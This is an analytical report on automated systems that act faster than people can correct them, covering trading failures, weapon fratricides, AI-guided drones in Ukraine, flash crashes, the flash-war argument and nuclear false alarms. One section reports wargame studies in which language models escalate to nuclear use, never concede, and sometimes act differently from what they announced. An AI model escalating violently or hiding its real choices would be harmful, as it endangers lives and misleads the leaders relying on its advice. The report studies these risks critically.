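**$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute**

At a constant rate of loss, a halt after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million and saved $409 million. But the rate was almost certainly not constant, because the attempted fix spread the fault. The SEC does not say when the fault spread. If it spread after 20 minutes, and the rate of loss was proportional to the number of faulty servers, then one server ran for 20 minutes and eight ran for 25, a total of 220 server-minutes. The first five minutes would then account for only about $10 million, and a halt at that point would have saved $450 million. A small position is also cheaper to exit than a huge one, so the $409 million estimate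 probably understates what Knight could have saved.

Knight's staff could have disconnected without understanding Power Peg. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect, and for having no automatic halt. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. At the average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in under a second.

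Ding could fairly call this a failure of organisation, since a few minutes' checking by a second technician might have prevented it, but poor organisation alone does not produce a loss this large. If clerks had been filling the orders by hand, the same confusion would have led to only a few hundred bad trades. The SEC likewise wrote that speed can turn an "otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Of the documented failures, Knight's is the clearest case of losses multiplying because the system acted quickly and people were slow to diagnose the fault.

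Knight could not reverse most of the trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those in only six stocks, where prices had moved the most, and Knight had to sell the positions left by the rest.

### One fault in many machines

The attempted fix at Knight did so much damage because all eight servers held the same old code. Scharre warns of a military version, "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of identical weapons attack their own side because of a software error or an enemy hack. Nothing like it has happened. The closest well-documented case of a known fault left running across a whole fleet comes from civil aviation.

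Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. Within weeks, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond. That December, it estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, the same software contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motor that MCAS used, as the instructions required, but at their speed they could not move the manual wheel meant to replace it.

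Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft within about three days. Stopping the fleet was quick once they had decided to do it, but the repair took well over a year, and American airlines did not fly the aircraft with passengers again until December 2020.

An airline that grounds a faulty type of aircraft can put its passengers on others. But a navy whose ships all have the same faulty identification equipment, as the American fleet did at the time of the *Gettysburg* accident, can't withdraw them all during a war. Using several designs would limit the damage from any one fault, but would also mean more training, more spare parts and more faults to find.

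One advantage of identical machines is that a single repair works for all of them, but it still has to reach them. The patch for the Patriot's drifting clock arrived at Dhahran on 26 February 1991, one day after the Scud strike. A modern network could deliver such a patch in minutes, but it could spread a faulty one just as fast, so a quick repair to a whole fleet needs at least as much checking as the original software.

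### When stopping is dangerous

Bainbridge thought the right response to a fault depends on what happens when the process stops. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

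Switching off a faulty missile defence is easy but leaves people exposed to attack. Suppose a faulty battery has a one in ten chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft in the next hour, killing its two crew. Suppose also that there is a one in 50 chance of a missile attack in that hour, which would kill 30 people if the battery were off and nobody if it were on. Leaving the battery on would lead to an average of 0.2 deaths and switching it off to 0.6, so the commander should leave it on. If the chance of an attack were only one in 500, switching it off would lead to an average of 0.06 deaths and would be the better choice.

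The commander therefore needs to know how likely an attack is as well as what is wrong with the battery. If Shukla is right that there was no anti-radiation missile threat where the Tornado was shot down, the battery's crew had very little need for its self-defence function. The crew of the *Gettysburg* had a much stronger reason to keep their defences running, since the Houthis had been attacking for hours.

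Commanders can also restrict a defence without switching it off, but this gives people another arrangement to misunderstand. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how this happened before a Patriot shot down the F/A-18C in 2003. The launchers were on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Not everyone had remembered that the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

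### Drones beyond recall

Operators can't stop a machine if their order doesn't reach it. Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones, so designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses its radio link. The enemy can defeat a drone that turns back just by jamming it, which gives designers a reason to make it carry on, even though nobody can then call it off.

According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, a pilot usually chooses the target, and software guides the drone the rest of the way if the signal fails. The pilot has then made the decision fairly recently, but can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. Some weapons may leave more to the software. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Kargu-2 drones used in Libya the year before could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that the drones had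 killed anyone, and the drones' Turkish manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target.

A more detailed case comes from Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, where a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station on 6 July 2026, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In the *New York Times* report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes how Ukrainian officials and drone experts think it worked. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone crashed into a wall as it approached.

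The drones probably never had contact with the operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, notes that they had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was sending radio signals.

*Times* reporters photographed Nvidia minicomputers in two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the *Times* did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, according to Meduza. A minicomputer also doesn't prove that a drone chooses targets, since it could be comparing the ground with stored pictures to stay on course. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s. The best evidence of target choice is the drone's code, which Ukrainian experts say lists the objects it could attack,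 but outsiders have only the experts' description of the code.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also relies on the *Times*, so it isn't independent confirmation. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026), published the day after the *Times* story, reported that neither organisation had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. This also may not have been the first such killing. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a 2024 test. The Zaporizhzhia account is credible, but much of it comes from one side in the war.

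If it is correct, people chose the gas station and the software failed to steer around a building. Nothing suggests that the drone mistook a person for a propane tank. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) also blames the deaths on an error in the flight path, and says separately that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Better navigation would not have made the attack acceptable, and a drone that reached the tanks might have killed more people.

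A radio link might have saved the three, because a pilot could have seen them running and turned away, though a pilot who had agreed to attack a gas station might well have carried on. The case is therefore weaker evidence that software picks the wrong targets than of what operators give up when they build a drone without a link, including the ability to see the result. These drones sent back no pictures, so the Russians would have had to learn about the crash some other way before they could correct the software for the next wave.

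Some experts told Kramer that weapons with AI could be safer than artillery, because a shell can't detect what it is about to hit. Nobody can recall a shell either, but it usually lands within a minute or two. A drone that flies 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour is in the air for 18 minutes, long enough for a queue to form at the pumps. A camera can make up for the longer flight only if the designers have also built the software to recognise people and break off the attack.

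## Interaction: can opposing automated systems start or widen a war?

A drone that nobody can recall eventually runs out of fuel. An exchange between two sides' machines could last longer, because each action gives the other side's machines something new to react to. The best-documented exchange of this kind is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

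### The flash crash

Investors were already worried about European government debt, and the main American share indexes were down more than 4 percent, when a fund manager's program began selling E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) reports that the program had 75,000 contracts to sell, worth more than $4 billion. Chilton sat on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which investigated the crash with the SEC. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

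| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling, and fast trading firms buy many of the contracts |
| 2:41 | Those firms start selling what they have bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than they had before |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stop E-Mini trading for five seconds |
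| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini starts to recover, but many individual shares keep falling |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are close to where they were before the plunge |

The indexes lost another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, according to the regulators' report, which TraderPlanet quotes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest but only 348 at the close. Some accounts, including the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, put the fall at over 9 percent in five minutes, but that figure seems to include losses from earlier in the day.

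The fund's program and the fast traders' programs each made the other trade more. When fast traders passed contracts among themselves, trading volume rose, which made the fund's program sell more, even though few long-term buyers had arrived. In its first 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute, according to figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, the whole market was trading about 220,000 contracts a minute. If that rate had lasted a full minute, the program's rule would have required almost 20,000 sales in the next minute.

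The five-second pause was far too short for anyone to diagnose the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and enough of them chose to buy. The pause covered only futures, so some individual shares went on to trade for as little as a penny. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports their concern that five seconds might be too short if important news had set off the fall.

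People still dispute the cause. The regulators put most weight on the fund's program, though Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". The commentary *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* asks why fast traders who were supposedly desperate to sell their contracts ended up with 200 more. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-Mini trade, found in 2017 that the most active fast traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. This finding matters most for the military comparison because it suggests that programs can run harmlessly for days and then help to produce a crash without changing their behaviour.

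### The flash-war argument

Scharre made the military comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), where he warned of a "flash war", a rapid escalation that opposing automated systems produce by reacting to one another. It would be an extreme form of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through actions that their authors did not expect to enlarge it. The argument needs five premises:

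1. The two sides' systems react to each other.
2. Nobody can test beforehand how they will behave together.
3. They act faster than leaders can intervene.
4. Their actions are serious enough to change political decisions.
5. Nobody can halt both sides at once, as an exchange can halt trading.

All five could hold in one confrontation and fail in another, so the argument works better as a checklist for particular weapons than as a general forecast.

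### Rules that escalate together

Many automated weapons can't set each other off, because nothing one does triggers the other. Two warships with Phalanx guns in automatic mode could face each other without firing, because the guns react to incoming missiles and don't launch any. Radar can be a trigger. In Iraq in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. The pilot made that decision, but software could easily follow the same rule and fire at a radar that locks on.

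Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways machines could start a conflict without anyone deciding to, through an encounter between autonomous craft in the air or under water, or through an automatic response to a cyberattack. They distinguish both from decision-support systems, which may push leaders towards war but leave the choice to them.

Opposing automated systems can escalate a confrontation even when each follows a moderate rule. Suppose that two rival navies, Blue and Red, patrol a disputed strait with drones, and each has software that keeps 20 percent more drones there than it last counted on the other side. Red starts with ten drones. If Red did not react to Blue, Blue's software would deploy twelve and stop. But Red's software follows the same rule, so the two sides take turns responding and the numbers keep growing.

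| Responses so far | Drones on the side that has just responded | Time if software responds every 10 seconds | Time if officers respond once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 seconds | 1 day |
| 5 | 25 | 50 seconds | 5 days |
| 10 | 62 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 10 days |
| 13 | 107 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 13 days |

The rule produces the same escalation at either speed, but officers who respond once a day have almost two weeks to realise that it makes no sense.

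If Blue sends *a* times as many drones as it sees, and Red sends *b* times as many as it sees, each full round multiplies the number of drones by *a* × *b*. The number grows if *a* × *b* is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. If *a* is 1.2, Blue might test its rule in a simulation that assumes Red sends only 80 percent as many drones as it sees. Each round would then multiply the drones by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the simulated confrontation would slowly die down. If Red's real figure is also 1.2, each round multiplies the drones by 1.44.

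Blue could test its own software perfectly and still mispredict the outcome, because the outcome also depends on a number in Red's software, which Red has good reason to keep secret. Blue can test many guesses for that number and learn how large it must be before the drone counts keep rising. But real systems respond to far more than a count of drones, so a navy could never test every possible opponent.

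### Time to intervene

The software in this example could order more than 100 drones into the strait in about two minutes, but the drones would take longer to get there. Even a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes more than an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres. This delay, which share prices don't have, is the best reason to doubt that wars will resemble flash crashes. Most attacks on another country also need a political leader's approval, which can take hours or days.

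Travel time helps only if the other side waits to see what happens. A system that reacts to a launch, or to a radar locking on, can respond long before anything hits. Opposing forces may also be very close together, as ships and aircraft often are in a disputed strait. Jamming, lasers and attacks on computers take almost no time to reach their targets. Leaders can also give approval in advance, so a government that has authorised its ships to defend themselves under certain conditions may have no further decision to make when those conditions arise.

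An exchange is also harder to stop than a failure on one side. Knight Capital could have ended its losses by disconnecting from the market. If Blue switches off its drones while Red's are still attacking, Blue may lose them all, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Correction time then includes the time the two governments need to contact each other and agree. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to President Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to arrive. Leaders can now talk within minutes, but they still have to believe each other. Scharre points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that fighting faster than leaders can decide would make a war harder to end as well as to contain.

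Speed can also add to the pressure to attack first. Michael Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed could help a country win sooner but also lose sooner, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. A government that believes it could lose quickly has less reason to wait for an explanation before it attacks.

### How leaders treat a mistake

Some incidents look like the start of a war but don't become one. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan by accident. Both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars with each other, but Pakistan did not fire back. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction, and it later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

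Leaders may also react less strongly when nobody dies. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response but then called them off, saying the estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Each of these incidents involved one missile, and governments had hours or days to think. Ten missiles in five minutes would be much harder to dismiss as a fault, especially if the other side's defences had already responded to the first three. A government also has to admit the mistake, and it may not know what its own system did until investigators check the records.

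The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how much can depend on a person's freedom to ignore a rule. On 23 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers agreed that if a missile site in Cuba shot down a U-2 spy plane, American aircraft would attack the site. Four days later, Soviet officers in Cuba shot one down without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy decided not to attack the site, but a machine following the agreed rule would have done so.

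In his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz considered how autonomous weapons might have changed this crisis if the United States had used them in its naval blockade of Cuba. A ship that fires automatically on anything crossing a line could make a threat more convincing, because no captain can lose his nerve. But this works only if the other side knows how the ship is programmed and believes that nobody can override it, and software is very hard to show to an enemy. The real blockade also depended on exceptions. On 25 October the Navy identified the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* by radio and let it through, whereas a ship programmed to fire on every vessel that crossed the line would have attacked it.

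Reimagining the Cuban missile crisis with automated systems can't prove that automation causes wars, because the outcome depends on the rules the author gives the machines. Software with a cautious rule might have been safer than the Soviet officers who fired at the U-2. But somebody would have had to write that rule before the crisis, without knowing about the *Bucharest* or Anderson's flight.

### Nobody to call a halt

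A financial exchange can halt all trading at once, and its members have agreed to obey. In their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton acknowledge that no one has this power in a war. They propose a treaty that would make both sides' systems pause when fighting grows too quickly, but concede that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause. Existing agreements on encounters at sea are not a substitute, because some require lookouts and others cover only crewed craft, according to Breaking Defense.

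A pause might also help less in a war. The five-second pause in Chicago worked because some traders saw low prices as a bargain and bought. No one on a battlefield has a similar reason to step in and calm the fighting, and either side could use the time to reload.

A country can sometimes stop a spiral without its enemy's agreement. If Blue's software can never send more than 30 drones, Red's software settles at 36 and the growth ends, though Blue must accept being outnumbered by six. The supply of weapons also limits a battlefield spiral, unlike a market one, because a missile works only once, while traders can sell the same contract repeatedly. With a large arsenal, that limit may come too late to help much. A self-imposed cap is more useful, but it tends to be left out of the flash-war argument.

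### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by the American think tank RAND, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the moves.

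Early in the game, Japan and the United States held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully automatic mode. China simply watched. Later, on the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand the blockade's purpose, and it failed. China then began a wider submarine campaign, in which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost. China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

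This sequence is better evidence of confusion than of speed, because no machines exchanged fire before anyone could react, and people decided to sink the submarine. The Chinese players probably thought that attacking uncrewed craft was a low-risk way to apply pressure, and they were wrong. Their mistake weakens the hope that wars between machines will stay small because nobody dies. Uncrewed craft may lower the stakes of the first few attacks while leaving each side unsure where the other will stop.

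RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves. A government that wants to avoid escalation may therefore have to accept a military disadvantage, at least for a while.

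Most of the evidence for flash wars comes from scenarios and illustrative games, a reliance that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes. In a 2023 experiment, CSIS gave 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Some players knew how much AI the rival used and others did not. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and more than 60 percent of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures.

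CSIS took this as evidence that AI does not make crises more dangerous by itself. But the experiment had only 29 players, so it could have detected only a large difference. The organisers had also fixed the rival's moves in advance, and people chose every response, so automated systems could not react to each other and cause a flash war. We therefore learn very little from the absence of one. The experiment does show that experienced officials may stay calm when they learn that a rival uses AI.

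An automated system that avoids escalation may encourage a less cautious opponent. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI-led and a human-led US National Security Council in a war game about Taiwan. The AI-led council was more measured, and China invaded. The human-led council was more aggressive early on, and China backed down. Each version was played only once, so the results can't show which approach is better.

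### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played rival nations over 14 turns. All five models escalated at first, and most occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). These models are now outdated, but later ones have also escalated.

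In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models predicted the other's action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

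These results are less alarming than they sound because the rules rewarded escalation. A good player would escalate regardless of what it would recommend to a real president. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model.

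The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Payne ran the same alliance crisis with several pairings, and the table shows one game from each pairing. On his scale, 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
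| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |

GPT-5.2 would have looked very safe in this crisis if it had been tested only against itself. Some of the difference may be chance, since each pairing played only one game, but the result fits the drone example, in which a rule that looks stable against one opponent keeps escalating against another.

Deadlines also changed what the models did. GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games that had to end by a certain turn. The games with deadlines had different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A last turn also differs from a shortage of time, because it removes a losing player's reason to wait without reducing its time to think.

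The simulation also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model intended. Only the side responsible knew when this had happened. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated a less severe choice. Leaders can discount a machine's error only if they have a credible way to learn that it was an error, which the players in Payne's simulation lacked.

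*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on expert-written scenarios, each with a list of options to choose from. Each model answered 9,514 prompts five times, for 380,560 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent.

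The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Payne counted games and Jensen's team counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

**1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent**

That is about half of Payne's figure, even though 2 percent is above the rate that Jensen's team found. His rules, an opponent who also escalates, and the different models could account for the rest. A rare action becomes likely if a system has enough chances to take it, and fast systems get more chances.

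The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The choice also depended on the country being advised. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The inconsistency between repeated answers is harder to defend, since officials who tested such a model once could easily misjudge what it would recommend in a crisis.

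These studies measure what models choose, not what happens when they act too fast for people to stop them. In the games, each player can take as long as it needs to move, and no human leader has a chance to step in. Armed forces also do not appear to be planning to give a language model the authority to launch anything. The results are most relevant to decision support, where a model could make a forceful option look normal to the people who decide. To study a flash war directly, researchers would need to run opposing systems against a clock, let human commanders interrupt them, and vary how much time the commanders had.

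### No flash war so far

Nobody has documented a flash war, but this is weak evidence against the idea because opposing systems have had few chances to start one. Governments have rarely let machines attack each other's forces without a person's approval. Both armies in Ukraine use drones with automatic target recognition, but they were already fighting a full-scale war, so a burst of escalation between machines would be hard to identify. Governments may also keep avoiding the conditions for a flash war. The Belfer Center expects senior American officials to limit the use of autonomous weapons in a blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation.

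Automated systems are more likely to widen a war than to start one. In peacetime, leaders usually have time to argue over a clash between two patrol drones. Once fighting has begun, leaders have already authorised force, crews expect attacks, and a damaged ship may belong to a country that was not yet involved.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how a smaller war could draw in great powers. Its model multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that their involvement escalates the war, and the chance that efforts to calm things down fail. The paper doesn't put numbers on these chances, but shorter deadlines could raise the last one sharply. For example, if they cut the success rate of those efforts from 90 to 80 percent, the failure rate would rise from 10 to 20 percent, doubling the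 risk of a great-power war.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that Cold War rivals kept smaller conflicts from becoming direct wars partly because they had hours to decide and could talk to each other. They also warn that Russian and American naval forces are now operating close to each other around the war in Sudan. If automated defences on those ships hit the wrong ship before the two governments had spoken, that would be dangerous even if it did not start a war by itself.

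## Nuclear warning: what time for checking has prevented

Leaders who receive a nuclear warning have minutes to act on it, which is far longer than anyone has to respond to a sudden jump in share prices but may still not be enough. People have to identify a false alarm before the deadline for launching, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

### The time available

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched missile could have arrived sooner, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Hart and Goldwater. Warning time also depended on the sensor. Satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, gave 25 to 30 minutes. Radars in the far north gave about 15, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. One early radar network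 gave only three to seven minutes for launches from submarines close to the coast. These sensor figures come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

In 1980 American officers had three stages for judging an alarm, called conferences. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. If the head of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, who could also start protecting their forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

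The table shows how these steps could use up the time. The six minutes for evaluating the alarm come from the false alarm of November 1979, and the other times are assumptions.

| Step | Land-based missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detect the launch | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Evaluate the alarm | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reach and brief the president | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
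| Send the order and launch | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for the president to decide | 12 minutes | None (6 minutes short) |

Twelve minutes is probably an overestimate, as Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defence secretary, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes. Hart and Goldwater also warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived.

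This deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the enemy's missiles land, a policy called launch on warning. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to see whether anything explodes and still retaliate. It might lose its land-based missiles and its leaders by waiting, so the pressure to hurry is real. But much of that pressure comes from policy, whereas a ship's crew with a missile 105 seconds away cannot choose to wait.

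### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning system, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. A later National Security Archive headline gave the number of missiles as 1,400. The attack was also plausible, because its pattern was that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

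The official account of the false alarm of 9 November 1979 is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Their command posts received some data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, this took eight minutes, and the test data ran for three.

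By then, ten fighters and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown denied this in his memo. He had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's records, so his account is probably more reliable.

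### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message that reported zero missiles. On 3 June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The times below come from Brown's next memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Hart and Goldwater.

| Time since the first false display | Event |
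|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and a display conference begins |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
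| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and NORAD's own screen, which got its data by another route, was clear. The incident lasted slightly longer than the flight of a land-based missile, but that comparison overstates the danger, because the officer who called the threat assessment conference mainly wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Even so, calling the conference set off other precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had ruled out a threat.

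The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. Technicians had added a check to catch a repeat, but it failed, and SAC crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious". He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

In one famous but doubtful story, the United States came within a minute of a decision. Gates wrote that William Odom, a military aide, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 commentary dated the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The number 2,200 fits June better,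 since the faulty chip filled the screens with twos and zeros. But Odom's own notes from the time, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened, so the story is weak evidence of how close either alarm came to a launch.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. A satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds, according to the AI Incident Database. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) attributes the error to software that could not handle such reflections.

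Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, RFE/RL reports, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He decided this in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, though an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Petrov later said that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellites. Ground radars had also found nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. In Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021), Petrov recalls that he became certain the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed.

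The radars could not have helped Petrov much when he made his decision. If Soviet radars gave about as much warning as American ones, they would have detected a missile roughly 15 minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection in the fifth minute was very weak evidence against an attack. The American officers could check faster because the faults in their systems lay between the sensors and the screens, and they only had to look at what the sensors were reporting. The Soviet fault was in the satellite system itself, so Petrov needed data from another kind of sensor, which could not yet have detected a missile.

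He therefore relied mostly on his idea of what an attack would look like. That led him to the right conclusion when his screen showed five missiles, but it would have misled him if it had shown what NORAD's screens showed in 1979.

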